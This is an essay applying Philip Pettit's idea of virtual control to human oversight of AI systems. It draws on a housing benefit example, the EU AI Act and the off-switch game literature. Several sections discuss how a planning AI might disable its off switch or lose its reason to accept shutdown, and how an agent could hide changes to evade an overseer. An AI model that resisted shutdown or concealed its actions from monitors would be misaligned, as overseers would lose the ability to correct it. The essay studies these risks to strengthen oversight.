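# Virtual control: power held in reserve as a model of human oversight

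## What it means to control something by standing ready

An editor reads an article, finds nothing she wants to change and sends it to the printer. She wrote none of it, yet most people would say she had some control over what her magazine published. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton University, calls this *virtual control*. An agent has virtual control of a process when it lets the process run, watches it and is ready to amend the result if it is unsatisfactory. Pettit is the main modern theorist of republicanism, a tradition (unrelated to the American party) that puts freedom from other people's power at the centre of politics. His idea matters for artificial intelligence because these systems now do a great deal of work that nobody directs step by step. If standing ready is a way of controlling something, people may be able to control such systems without running them. Otherwise,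 much of what is called human oversight is weaker than control.

Pettit distinguished virtual control from *active control* in 2006. Someone with active control steers a process, continually adjusting the means to get the result she wants. An author has active control over her text because she picks the words and strikes them out when they don't work. An editor leaves all that to the author, but she has control because she can amend or reject what the author produces. Pettit calls this kind of virtual control *editorial control*.

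The editor controlled the article even though she changed nothing in it, because she would have stepped in if it had needed changes. If the third paragraph had libelled somebody, she would have cut it, and if the argument had failed halfway through, she would have sent the piece back. The porter who carried the envelope from the author's door to the press also left every word as it was, but he would have carried anything. Her control covers a whole range of possible articles, most of which nobody ever wrote. It is real but rather hard to see when an article needs no changes, because then neither she nor the porter alters the text.

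### Power that nobody uses

Republican thinkers have long written about unused power, mostly from the perspective of the people who live under it. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, begins with interference. One agent interferes in another's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Attaching a penalty to an option counts as replacing it, because speaking one's mind and speaking one's mind and being fined for it are different options. Misrepresentation includes deception and manipulation.

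An agent dominates a person in a choice when the agent has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will, even if the agent never does. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire workers for speaking out for or against the government, but who lets them say what they like at election time. Nobody loses a job, but in Pettit's view the workers still lack freedom of speech because they speak by permission.

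The classic example is the kindly master. The Romans used *dominatio* for the relation between a master and a slave, and republicans have always insisted that the relation stays the same when the master is kind. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, quotes the seventeenth-century writer Algernon Sidney: "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world". Pettit also recalls that in 1766 the British Parliament withdrew the Stamp Act, a tax the American colonists hated, but asserted its full authority to make laws that bound them. This claim to be their master was one of the things that particularly enraged the colonists.

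Shand (2014), reviewing Pettit's short book *Just Freedom*, describes his image of a horse on a free rein, which may go where it likes but has a rider who can take up the reins whenever he chooses. Simpson's critical study of the theory, *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), cites another of Pettit's images, in which a doorkeeper can shut open doors at will. The doorkeeper has control because he can shut the doors, however unlikely he is to do so.

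People tend to resist that last claim because if the door is open and will stay open, nobody seems to have lost anything. Part of the republican answer is that someone who depends on a doorkeeper has reason to keep him happy, by laughing at his jokes and avoiding topics that annoy him, and may do this for years without the doorkeeper ever interfering. Pettit holds that nobody can become free this way, since a person who needs the favour of the powerful still lives under their will.

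In his view, it also does not help if the ruler has a settled good character rather than a passing good mood. A virtuous ruler would behave well more reliably than one who happened to feel generous. But real virtue leaves its owner a choice, so it can fail through corruption or weakness of will. The subjects would still depend on its not failing, and only an external check on the ruler would change that.

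### The key to the alcohol cupboard

The effect of such a check is easiest to see when the interference is welcome. In Pettit's example, which Simpson retells, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and has her promise not to return it until at least 24 hours after he asks for it. One evening he asks for the key, she refuses, and he goes without a drink.

She has interfered by closing an option he had, but she hasn't dominated him, because she acted on terms he laid down. Suppose instead that she makes him wait because he irritates her, or because she has decided for herself that he ought to drink less. He still gets the key after 24 hours, but now he is subject to her will, even if she means well. In another version of Pettit's story, a friend keeps the passport of someone who spends too much on weekends abroad, and returns it only at a week's notice.

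So it is possible to dominate someone without interfering, as the kindly master does, and to interfere without dominating, as the friend with the key does. The difference is who controls the power to interfere. If the person subject to that power controls it, it doesn't threaten his freedom, however often it blocks him.

### The same power seen from the saddle

On the republican account, a rider who lets the reins hang still makes the horse unfree, because he could pick them up. That ability also puts him in charge of the ride. Republicans object to this kind of power on behalf of those under it, but an overseer, meaning the person or body that holds the power to intervene in a system, would want it. It would be odd to accept that a master has power over a slave he never interferes with, but deny that a person can have power over a machine they leave alone.

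The argument also shows why people should want an overseer at all. Suppose a city lets an automated system decide housing benefit claims. Decisions arrive quickly and most are generous, but neither the claimants nor anyone acting for them can question a decision, reverse it or switch the system off. A republican would say that these claimants, like the slave with the gentle master in Sidney's example, are doing well but depend for it on something they cannot control.

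Theorists disagree about who or what can dominate, so *domination* may not be strictly the right word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018, substantially revised September 2025) reports that Pettit and his closest allies reserve the word for agents, whether individuals or organised groups, while other theorists apply it to markets, norms and whole social systems. The entry's example of domination without a master is a warehouse where algorithms assign the work, cut the hours of people who fall short and even dismiss them, typically with no way for a worker to contest the result. On Pettit's stricter view, a dominator has to understand what a choice is, recognise the options in front of a person, and be able to decide whether to interfere with them. A household robot that straightens the furniture every evening is an agent by his definition, but it can do none of these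 things. It is debatable how much of this a current AI system can do.

The claimants' complaint holds either way. In 2019 Pettit himself considered a state directed by a robot with no will of its own, built to do whatever its citizens might wish, and rejected the idea for two reasons. He thought no robot could keep the law up to date with changes in culture, technology and people's sense of their own interests. He also thought that, even if one could, people would need some way of deciding whether to install it and whether to keep it, or later generations would live under the will of whoever had set it up. The first reason is a prediction about machines and looks less safe than it did in 2019, but the second holds however good the robot becomes, because the people behind it can still dominate others even if the robot can't.

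Even if a designer could make a machine, unlike a prince, incapable of abusing its position, people would usually still depend on whoever could retrain or replace it. Pettit's theory does leave some room for such a safeguard. According to Simpson, Pettit accepts a check inside the agent so long as it disables the agent, as a phobia does.

The republican remedy has the same structure as the promise about the key. People who live under a system need power over it and over those who run it, but they can leave that power unused as long as the system serves them well. In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit asks that citizens share this control over the state equally.

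### Why the power alone is not enough

The comparison between the master and the overseer fails in one important respect, because the capacity to interfere is nearly sufficient for domination but not for oversight. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, republicans think that a lazy slaver dominates just as a benevolent one does, since the evil lies in his ability to interfere, whether or not he is willing to. Pettit adds that a dominator must know about this power, because someone unaware of having the means to interfere is strictly speaking unable to. The dominator does not, however, need to monitor the people he dominates.

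Suppose a lazy editor has full authority over every line of her magazine and knows it, but for the past year she has sent each issue to the printer unopened. Her authors may still have reason to flatter her, and in that respect she resembles the lazy slaver. But she has no influence on the magazine's content, so she controls it no more than the porter does.

She has kept a *reserve power*, a capacity to intervene that someone holds but isn't using. Virtual control is a reserve power combined with watching and readiness to intervene, however exactly those two conditions are defined. An editor who never reads what she prints isn't watching, and one who reads everything but prints pieces she objects to because she can't face a quarrel with the author isn't ready to intervene. Both still hold the reserve power, so both could truthfully tell the magazine's owner that nothing appears in it without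 their authority.

Without this line between reserve power and virtual control, we would find control everywhere. Republicans already face a similar problem with domination. Almost any few people could gang up on almost any one person, so Simpson concludes that if unused power is enough to make someone unfree, nobody who lives in society is ever free. Defenders of the theory have tried to avoid this conclusion, for instance by counting only groups that are poised to act together. The problem would be worse for control. Anyone in a theatre who can reach the fire alarm would count as controlling the play, merely because they could stop it.

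For a people to control its government, Pettit (2013), in *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, requires that they have influence over it and that this influence push it in a direction they find acceptable. Someone who owns a switch but never thinks of using it has a possible influence, but she gives it no direction.

### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of human oversight often use two phrases that describe different jobs. A *human in the loop* must approve each action before it takes effect. A *human on the loop* supervises while the system acts by itself, and may step in. In the housing benefit office, an official in the loop signs every decision before the letter goes out. An official on the loop watches as the system decides claims and sends the letters, and she can halt it or reverse what it has done.

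Virtual control resembles the arrangement called "human on the loop", in which the system runs while an official watches and acts only if something displeases her. An official in the loop has an actual part in every decision, because no result is issued without her signature, though she doesn't shape the result as an author would. If an official on the loop does nothing, every result goes through, whereas inaction by an official in the loop stops all of them and leaves claimants waiting.

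The editor is in the loop for publication, because nothing goes to the printer until she approves it. But she has only virtual control over the writing, since the author works alone and she steps in if the outcome is poor. The rider with the slack rein is a clearer example of a human on the loop, because the horse doesn't wait for his approval before each step.

"In the loop" and "on the loop" both describe a position in a procedure, and a person can hold either position while doing very little. An official who signs every letter unread is in the loop, but she has no more control over the decisions than the porter had over the article. Her colleague on the loop, who has a stop button but isn't paying attention, holds a reserve power. The colleague has virtual control only if she is following what the system does and would press the button when it went wrong.

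## The case that standing ready is real control

The idea of virtual control grew out of a puzzle about how economists explain everyday behaviour. Rational-choice theorists apply economic models to social life, using self-interest to explain why people follow norms or put up with oppressive governments. But outside markets, people seldom seem to think in those terms. They return a telephone call because it would be rude not to, and they help a friend because that is what friends do. In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, which draws on work he began publishing in 1993, Pettit (2000) compares the calculating mind in these theories to a mechanism inside a black box that looks empty.

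One reply, which Pettit finds in the economist Gary Becker, is that people pursue their interests unconsciously. Pettit thinks this is about as plausible as classical Freudianism, because it would make self-deception the normal human condition rather than an occasional failing. He suggests instead that self-interest usually stays in the background. People are on "cultural pilot", doing what is customary or what friends expect, until a decision seriously threatens their interests. Then alarm bells ring, and they start to consider what they could lose and usually act to protect themselves. Someone might help a friend move a sofa without a second thought, but start weighing their own interests if the friend wanted six months' salary. People differ in how much it takes to alarm them, and some make the sacrifice anyway, so Pettit claims only that the mechanism is fairly reliable.

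### A ball that never touches the posts

If the bells never ring, self-interest has caused nothing, so it is hard to see how it could explain anything. Pettit answers with a toy example. A ball rolls in a straight line, in accordance with Newton's laws, because nothing pushes it. Little posts along each side would send the ball back to its path if it strayed, but it never does.

The posts explain why the ball would have kept more or less to its line if a gust of wind had caught it, though not why it set off in a straight line or why it keeps going in one. Pettit calls the posts *standby causes*, and he calls what they explain *resilience*, which is the persistence of a pattern across a range of possible disturbances, including those that never happen. On a still day, the ball would follow the same path with or without the posts, but anyone with a stake in the result would still want them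 there.

Pettit finds the same structure in real explanations. The philosopher David Lewis explained conventions, such as driving on the right, by people's interest in coordinating with each other, though he accepted that most drivers keep right out of habit. Lewis added that if the habit stopped serving their interests, it would be "overridden and corrected by conscious reasoning". So habit guides the driving while the interest is on standby. Pettit also gives the example of American slavery. Slaveholders described their conduct in more or less religious terms, but he thinks their economic interests explain why the institution survived repeated moral challenges until the Civil War.

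In an earlier article, *Functional Explanation and Virtual Selection* (1996), he had proposed reading functionalism, which explains institutions by what they do for a society, as a programme for explaining their resilience. In 2000 he used golf clubs as an example. People may have joined them only because they liked hitting a ball. But if the fees rose, members who thought of leaving would notice how many useful business contacts they had made there, and many would stay. Biologists explain the equal numbers of males and females in many species in a similar way. If males became scarce, parents who produced more sons than average would have more grandchildren, and the shortage would shrink.

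The editor in the previous section is also a standby cause. The author made this month's article good, but because the editor was ready to step in, the magazine would still have printed something acceptable if the author had had a bad month. The fact that she did nothing for the article doesn't mean she did nothing for the magazine.

### Why resilience is not yet control

A pattern can be resilient without anyone controlling it. Pettit gives an example, though he uses it to make a different point. The media publicise every outrageous crime, the public reacts with fury, and politicians who want to be re-elected have to echo that fury in a television sound bite, which they can only do by promising harsher sentences. If a government persuaded by criminologists introduces lighter sentences, crime may fall overall, but somebody will sooner or later commit an outrageous offence of the kind that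 now carries a lighter sentence, and the country will drift back to harsh punishment. Harsh sentencing is then very resilient, but nobody controls it. The politicians may privately want lighter sentences, and the public may never have thought about sentencing policy as a whole.

For a mechanism that restores a pattern to count as oversight, the overseer's own view of what is satisfactory has to determine the pattern. This is why Pettit asks that a people's influence over its government also have a direction. A faulty thermostat that switches the heating on and off at random influences the temperature at least as much as a sound one does, but it doesn't hold the room at twenty degrees or any other temperature. A sound thermostat controls the temperature all afternoon, even if it does nothing because the room happens to stay at twenty.

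The difference suggests a two-part test. The results should still meet the overseer's standard if the process changes, and they should change to suit her if her standard changes while the process stays the same. If an editor came to dislike long sentences, for example, her magazine would soon have fewer of them. The posts beside the ball pass only the first part of the test, because they keep the ball on its old line even if people now want it to go elsewhere.

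### Correction and anticipation

A power held in reserve can affect results through correction or anticipation. With correction, the author libels somebody and the editor cuts the paragraph. With anticipation, the author leaves the libel out because he expects her to cut it and to think less of him. Pettit's account of resilience includes both effects, because the standby mechanism tends to inhibit departures from the pattern or reverse them. The alarm bells he describes bring back people who have broken with a custom as well as people who are only thinking about it.

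In Pettit's original case, one person has both the habit and the interest that stands behind it. An editor and an author are two people, so correction and anticipation can occur separately. Correction depends on what the editor would actually do, while anticipation depends on what the author believes she would do. In his 2026 paper, Pettit quotes Thomas Hobbes's remark that "reputation of power is power", which is close to literally true of anticipation. An author who has heard that the editor is ferocious will check his facts even if she stopped reading carefully years ago. A new editor who misses nothing will catch authors' mistakes, but she won't make authors more careful until they know how thorough she is.

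An overseer's reputation is useful but easily damaged, because if one author gets away with a libel, others may hear about it. Reputation also does little about honest mistakes, since an author who doesn't know a claim is false has no reason to remove it. An overseer who relies on being feared therefore still needs to be able to correct false claims.

### What an overseer needs

Some of the conditions for virtual control come from Pettit, and others follow from the argument so far. His definition includes watching, and his work on alarm bells adds some detail. He says the bells have to carry information, and he lists facts that could serve as signals. A person may be in an unusual situation, or in one that has gone badly for them before. They may see others in the same position doing better, or their own behaviour may have begun to drift.

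All of these have counterparts in the housing benefit office. A claim may be unlike any the system has handled, or of a kind it got wrong last year. A neighbouring city may refuse half as many people, or the refusal rate may rise slowly from month to month. So the official can keep track of the results without reading every letter, as long as signals like these reach her when something is wrong.

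She also needs a standard of what is satisfactory. In Pettit's account of everyday behaviour, the standard is the level of self-interest below which the alarm bells ring. The general requirement is an inference from the point about direction, since nobody can push results towards an acceptable outcome without some idea of what is acceptable. An official who can see every decision but has no view about which ones are wrong has no basis for correcting them. The standard can be loose. An editor who will print almost anything true and legal has less control over her magazine than a fussy one, but she still has some.

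The most familiar condition is material capacity, which means the overseer must have the means to change the result, such as a working halt button or the authority to reverse a decision. She must also know that she has them. Pettit sets this condition for domination, and it carries over to oversight. If the official's computer account includes permission to suspend the system but nobody has told her, she is no better off than if she lacked it.

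The overseer must also be free to use the power. This condition comes from Pettit, who asked in 2019 whether individual officials dominate citizens when they impose the state's laws on them. He argued that they usually don't, because dominating someone requires being able to interfere at will, which means being able to interfere or refrain without significant difficulty or loss. Judges sometimes say that they have no choice about a sentence, and he takes them more or less at their word, since refusing to impose it could endanger their position.

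Pettit used this to show that a state can dominate people even when none of its officials does. Applied to oversight, it means that an official who would lose her job for halting the benefit system isn't free to halt it. Much of the control then belongs to whoever put her job at risk. But every intervention has some drawback, if only an afternoon's delay in payments, and if any drawback cancelled the power, nobody would have it. So the condition has to be about drawbacks serious enough to take the choice away in practice, and some cases will be hard to judge.

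Pettit's definition also includes readiness to amend the result. The requirement that this readiness be settled is an inference from his account of resilience. Posts don't make the ball's path resilient if somebody carries them indoors whenever it gets windy. Similarly, an editor's readiness has to survive a late deadline, a friendship with the author and a run of a hundred articles that needed no changes. If any of these conditions makes it lapse, she controls the magazine only when that condition is absent.

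The last condition, also inferred, is independence from the process. The posts work because they are fixed to the ground; if they were fixed to the ball, they would move with it. An official lacks this independence if all she knows about the system's decisions comes from a summary the system writes, or if over the years she has come to regard whatever it usually decides as normal. Independence is doubtful even in Pettit's original case, because a custom can shape what people think is good for them. When the bells ring and they consult their interests, they may then be judging the custom partly by standards that came from it.

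### Putting numbers on readiness

Most of these conditions come in degrees, and so does virtual control. Let *q* be the chance that the overseer corrects a given departure from her standard. To do that she has to notice it, be able to correct it, and be willing to. If *n* is the chance that she notices, *a* the chance that she is able to act once she has noticed, and *w* the chance that she is willing once she has noticed and is able, then

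*q* = *n* × *a* × *w*.

Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer's chances of noticing a departure, being able to correct it, and being willing to correct it are each 0.9. Then *q* is about 0.73, so she lets more than a quarter of departures stand. If she notices only half of them and the other two chances stay the same, *q* falls to about 0.41. Because the chances multiply, an overseer who notices only half the departures would correct only half of them even if she were always able and willing to.

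An average can also hide a failure to catch the most serious errors. An official who catches all of ninety small errors and misses all of ten grave ones has noticed nine in ten overall, but her *q* for grave errors is zero. It is therefore safer to calculate *q* separately for each kind of departure.

Anticipation adds another step. Suppose the firm that runs the benefit system earns a bonus for holding down spending, and could quietly tighten a rule so that some valid claims fail. It gains *g* if the change stands and loses *L* if the official reverses it, perhaps through a fine. If the firm cares only about its average return, it refrains when the expected gain is smaller than the expected loss:

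(1 − *q*)*g* < *qL*.

Equivalently, the firm refrains when *q* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *L*), so the chance of correction needed to deter the firm falls as the loss grows.

| Loss if corrected, compared with the gain | Chance of correction that must be exceeded | What the firm does at *q* = 0.73 | What the firm does at *q* = 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 1.00 (impossible) | Tightens the rule | Tightens the rule |
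| One third of the gain | 0.75 | Tightens the rule | Tightens the rule |
| Equal to the gain | 0.50 | Refrains | Tightens the rule |
| Three times the gain | 0.25 | Refrains | Refrains |

An overseer who only reverses violations, without penalizing the violator, deters nobody. The firm might as well try, since at worst it ends up where it started. But when the loss from being corrected equals the gain from succeeding, the official's attention matters a great deal. If the firm has a hundred chances to tighten a rule, at a *q* of 0.73 it never does so, and she has nothing to correct. At 0.41 it does so every time, and about sixty of the changes stand. The city could deter the firm at 0.73 with a loss of just over a third of the gain, but at 0.41 the loss would have to be about one and a half times the gain, roughly four times as much.

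A real firm would go by its own estimate of *q*. If it knows that the official checks the system only on Mondays, it faces no risk on Tuesday, whatever her average is. It could also respond to a high *q* by hiding its changes better, which lowers the chance that she notices. The simple model leaves this out because it treats *q* as fixed. Anticipation doesn't always favour the overseer, since an agent clever enough to be deterred may also be able to conceal what it does.

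Anticipation works only on agents that respond to incentives, and an ordinary software fault doesn't. If a badly written rule wrongly refuses a hundred claims, it refuses the same hundred whether or not anyone is watching, and at a *q* of 0.73, about twenty-seven of those refusals stand. The firm that tests the software may still look for faults more carefully if it expects the official to find them. But if neither the system nor anyone behind it responds to gains and losses, she can only correct errors. The firm could also retrain the system on decisions she has reversed, and it might then make fewer mistakes, but that improvement would come from corrections she had made, not from power she held in reserve.

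### Was the standby party ever idle?

Pettit's examples of standby causes are open to the objection that the supposed standby was working all along. Planters bought slaves in a market and profited from their labour, so it seems odd to say that economic interest stayed in the background until somebody challenged slavery. People often compare fees before they join a golf club. Someone tempted to cheat may hold back partly because it is wrong and partly because of what others would think, and perhaps neither reason would have been enough by itself. Such cases are hard to divide into ordinary times, when people follow custom, and emergencies, when they act from self-interest.

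In *The virtual reality of the invisible hand*, Tieffenbach (2016) also has doubts about Pettit's proposal. She examines invisible-hand explanations, in which people pursuing their own ends produce a social pattern that no one intended. She distinguishes normative, historical and theoretical versions and finds virtual self-interest helpful for understanding all three. But she argues that it may not reconcile the economist's picture of the mind with the ordinary one, which was Pettit's aim.

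Pettit can concede some of this objection. He says that self-interest probably plays an active part at least sometimes, and that he assumes it never does to show that his explanation would hold even in that worst case. He also expects that whatever makes a pattern resilient has often helped it to survive in the past. But if self-interest is active most of the time, the standby model describes much less of social life than he suggests.

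This difficulty does far less damage to the case for oversight, where the standby party is a separate agent. A slaveholder's motives of custom and self-interest are hard to tell apart, but the benefit office can log every decision its official reverses. If the log records no reversals this year, she has been on standby as far as correction goes. If she had been intervening all along, she would have had active control as well, so her interventions would not show that she lacked control.

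Anticipation complicates this reply. If the author writes every paragraph with the editor in mind, the editor's power affects the article even if she never changes a word, so an unmarked manuscript understates her influence. That helps the case for virtual control, but it makes the log harder to interpret, because an official who has never reversed a decision may have deterred every abuse or may have missed them all.

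Another difficulty for Pettit is that prompting the standby party to act might upset the pattern instead of restoring it. In his account, people stop to consider their interests when following a custom harms those interests too much, and one might expect them to abandon the custom. A golfer who thinks hard about the new fee may well resign. Whether the pattern is restored depends on what people's interests favour once they stop to think or, with an overseer, on the standard she applies. If the benefit official judges the system only by its budget, a run of generous but correct awards will prompt her to cut them, and the claimants would be better off if she had less virtual control.

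An overseer who never has to act is lucky in one way, just as someone who owns a fire extinguisher is lucky never to have had a fire. But this luck doesn't settle whether she was in control, which depends on what she would have done if the system had gone wrong.

The worry does show that a good record proves little. Suppose the benefit system makes a serious error once in every thousand decisions on average, with each decision independent of the others. The chance that a run of a thousand contains no serious error is still about 37 per cent, and the record of such a run would look the same whether the official was alert or asleep. Even when errors do occur, a log of corrections lists only those that somebody noticed.

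To find out whether the official can really step in, the city has to test her. It could slip twenty wrong decisions in among the real ones, without warning her, and see how many she finds and reverses. If she catches and reverses eighteen, that is fair evidence that she notices errors of that kind and can correct them. It is weaker evidence that she would be willing to step in when it mattered, because reversing a single planted decision carries very little risk for her, whereas halting the whole system on a Friday afternoon might carry a great deal.

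## The case that people can oversee AI in this way

Suppose the housing benefit system decides 10,000 claims a day, and an official needs five minutes to check one properly. If officials had to approve every decision, the city would need more than a hundred of them doing nothing else, and they would be redoing most of the work the city bought the system to do. If they step in only when something looks wrong, and one claim in a hundred needs half an hour of an official's time, seven officials are enough. The other 9,900 claimants still get their answer the same day.

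This argument from scale is the main practical reason for putting people on the loop, where they supervise and can step in, rather than in the loop, where they approve every action. Supervision leaves people in charge and keeps the benefit of automation, most of which is lost if they have to approve everything. Approval is also less safe than it sounds, because a city that can't afford a hundred careful officials may well hire ten who sign letters unread.

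Government by algorithm could dominate people less than government by officials does, according to an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that Hamilton (2025) reports in *Digital Domination*. They argue that an algorithm has no will to impose, leaves officials less discretion in applying the law, and makes decisions that don't vary with mood, hunger or pride. But they add that if a bank lets an algorithm decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge the result, and citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials. Otherwise the algorithm may only pass on the will of whoever made it, which was also Pettit's worry about a state run by a robot.

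### What the person needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what makes a human overseer effective. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They say an overseer can reliably avert a risk only if she has *causal power* (some action open to her would avert it), *epistemic access* (she knows about the risk and the action), *self-control* (she can carry the action out) and *fitting intentions* (she wants to carry it out). They argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

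How much causal power an overseer needs depends on the job. Someone overseeing a factory robot might need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a ranking and report the problem. A button that isn't connected to anything is a "pseudo-option". *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding is about how they saw their role, not how well they performed, but it suggests that an overseer with only pseudo-options may stop thinking of the outcome as hers.

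Epistemic access requires only enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know what to do about it. Self-control can fail simply because a job is dull. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of driverless vehicles, where a normal person's mind wanders. To show why fitting intentions matter, they imagine a university admissions overseer who has all the power, knowledge and self-control she needs, but who is racist and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

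These conditions fit the earlier formula fairly well. Epistemic access affects whether the overseer notices a departure, causal power affects whether she can correct it, and fitting intentions affect whether she is willing to. Self-control affects how well she pays attention and follows through.

Sterz and colleagues' account matches Pettit's less closely on the freedom to use the power. They count an option as real even if it is unattractive, such as halting a whole production line for no reason. By that standard, an official who would lose her job for halting the benefit system still has causal power, whereas on Pettit's account a loss that serious means she can't intervene at will. Sterz and colleagues do say that she must be free in her actions, but they don't say how much pressure would take that freedom away. They treat such pressures as factors that help or hinder oversight. For example,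 an overseer who has to file a report on each override may let bad outputs stand because she can't think of a good explanation.

They also list independence from the system only as one of these influences. One remedy they mention is showing the overseer the system's answer after she has reached her own. Their definition describes a person in a given situation, so it doesn't by itself require her readiness to last from one situation to the next.

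Better job and interface design can help with some of this. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and on research into what makes work motivating, and connects the four conditions to interface design. But it also says that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests or bad intentions from overseeing badly.

### Control without anyone at the switch

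Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give less importance to the person operating the system. In 2018 they proposed an account of *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, with two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. *Tracing* requires that an outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it.

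*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes tracking as control that responds to people's reasons and not merely to their signals. A benefit system might halt whenever an official presses a key, but otherwise refuse claims that she and her colleagues would all think valid. Such a system follows her signals without tracking her reasons.

Tracking supplies the standard that virtual control needs, and it resembles the test that results should change when the overseer's standard does. Tracing ensures that somebody understands the system. But a well-designed system could meet both conditions with nobody watching it run or able to stop it. Meaningful human control therefore usefully complements standing ready, since it makes departures from the standard rarer, but someone still has to catch those that occur.

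### The duties in European law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It also sets the overseer the standard of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues went through the list of what an overseer must be able to do, using the text the European Parliament approved in March 2024. The right-hand column below relates each ability to virtual control.

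| What the overseer must be able to do | What it contributes to virtual control |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and failures | Watching |
| (b) Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Independence, though knowing about a bias may not remove it |
| (c) Interpret its output correctly | Watching, but with no mention of the system's inputs |
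| (d) Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The means to correct a single result |
| (e) Intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure | The means to stop the whole process |

Each duty applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so a court may have to decide how much is enough in a given case. Article 26 also requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority and support make an official freer to use the stop button.

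The law's largest omission is the overseer's willingness to intervene. Sterz and colleagues find little in the law that corresponds to fitting intentions, because it regulates conduct rather than motives, although heavy penalties give firms a reason to comply. An office could fulfil all five duties and still have an overseer who would never reverse a decision.

The duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as deciding benefit claims, and the later one to AI built into products that safety law already regulates.

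### A system with a reason to leave the switch alone

A stop button helps only if the system leaves it working. Benefit software will, but a more capable system that plans ahead might not, because almost any goal is harder to reach after a shutdown. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Russell also co-wrote the best-known argument that a machine could have a reason to keep its off switch.

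*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action. It can act without consulting the human, propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. It is designed to maximise value for her but is unsure what she values. She knows what the action is worth to her.

Suppose the robot estimates a 0.6 chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off yields 0. If the robot waits and she is a perfect judge, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Waiting yields 4 more than acting at once because she prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 10.

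Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad. Waiting is still better when the robot is very confident that the action is good, but by a smaller margin. Nobody has to force such a robot to accept the human's veto, because it learns something about its own goal from her decision.

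Real judges make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the model to humans who choose wrongly at any given rate. If she errs at rate *e*, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

At *e* = 0.4 this equals 2, and the robot gains nothing by asking. The error rate at which this happens depends on how good the robot is. If a good action would gain as much as a bad one would lose, and the action is more likely to be good than bad, the robot gains by asking only when the human's error rate is below the chance that the action is bad. She must therefore err less than 10% of the time if the robot is right 90% of the time, and less than 1% if it is right 99% of the time.

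Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. They say, for example, that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also concede that a robot too unsure of what people want is no longer useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from.

The human in this game is in the loop, because the robot waits for her answer. Suppose she is instead on the loop, so that the robot announces its action and goes ahead unless she stops it. If *q* is her chance of stopping a bad action and *f* her chance of wrongly stopping a good one, the expected value is 2 + 4*q* − 6*f*. Even the inattentive overseer from the previous section, with a *q* of 0.41, raises it from 2 to about 3.6 if she never stops a good action. The advantage of being on the loop is that missing a bad action leaves the result no worse than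 having no overseer, so she can make it worse only by stopping good actions. This assumes that she can still stop a bad action in time when she notices it.

### What the result assumes

The off-switch game is played once, and it assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about what she values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what she values from that source, and then decide what to do. The game also assumes that asking her takes no time or effort, but asking a busy official always takes some.

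The designers also have to build the robot's uncertainty correctly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes cases where a programmer's error in the robot's model of human values removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which a machine serves a person's goals while learning what they are.) A robot that has wrongly ruled out the truth about what people want won't learn it from being told to stop. Carey prefers a system whose obedience depends on one small, verified module working, rather than on its whole model of human values being right.

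In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Tom Everitt later showed that four formal conditions are enough to ensure that such a robot never stays on when a vigilant human would ask it to shut down. But two of these require that the robot know everything the human observes and that the human never ask for an unnecessary shutdown. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) drops some other simplifications, allowing for people with limited reasoning ability and for preferences that don't fit on a single scale.

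The most damaging reply concerns what the human knows. In Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, she is perfectly rational but no longer sees everything the machine sees. Their example is an assistant that helps her delete some files. Her operating system is either version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The code for the job works on only one of them, and only the assistant knows which. Each combination is equally likely, with these values if the code runs:

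| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |
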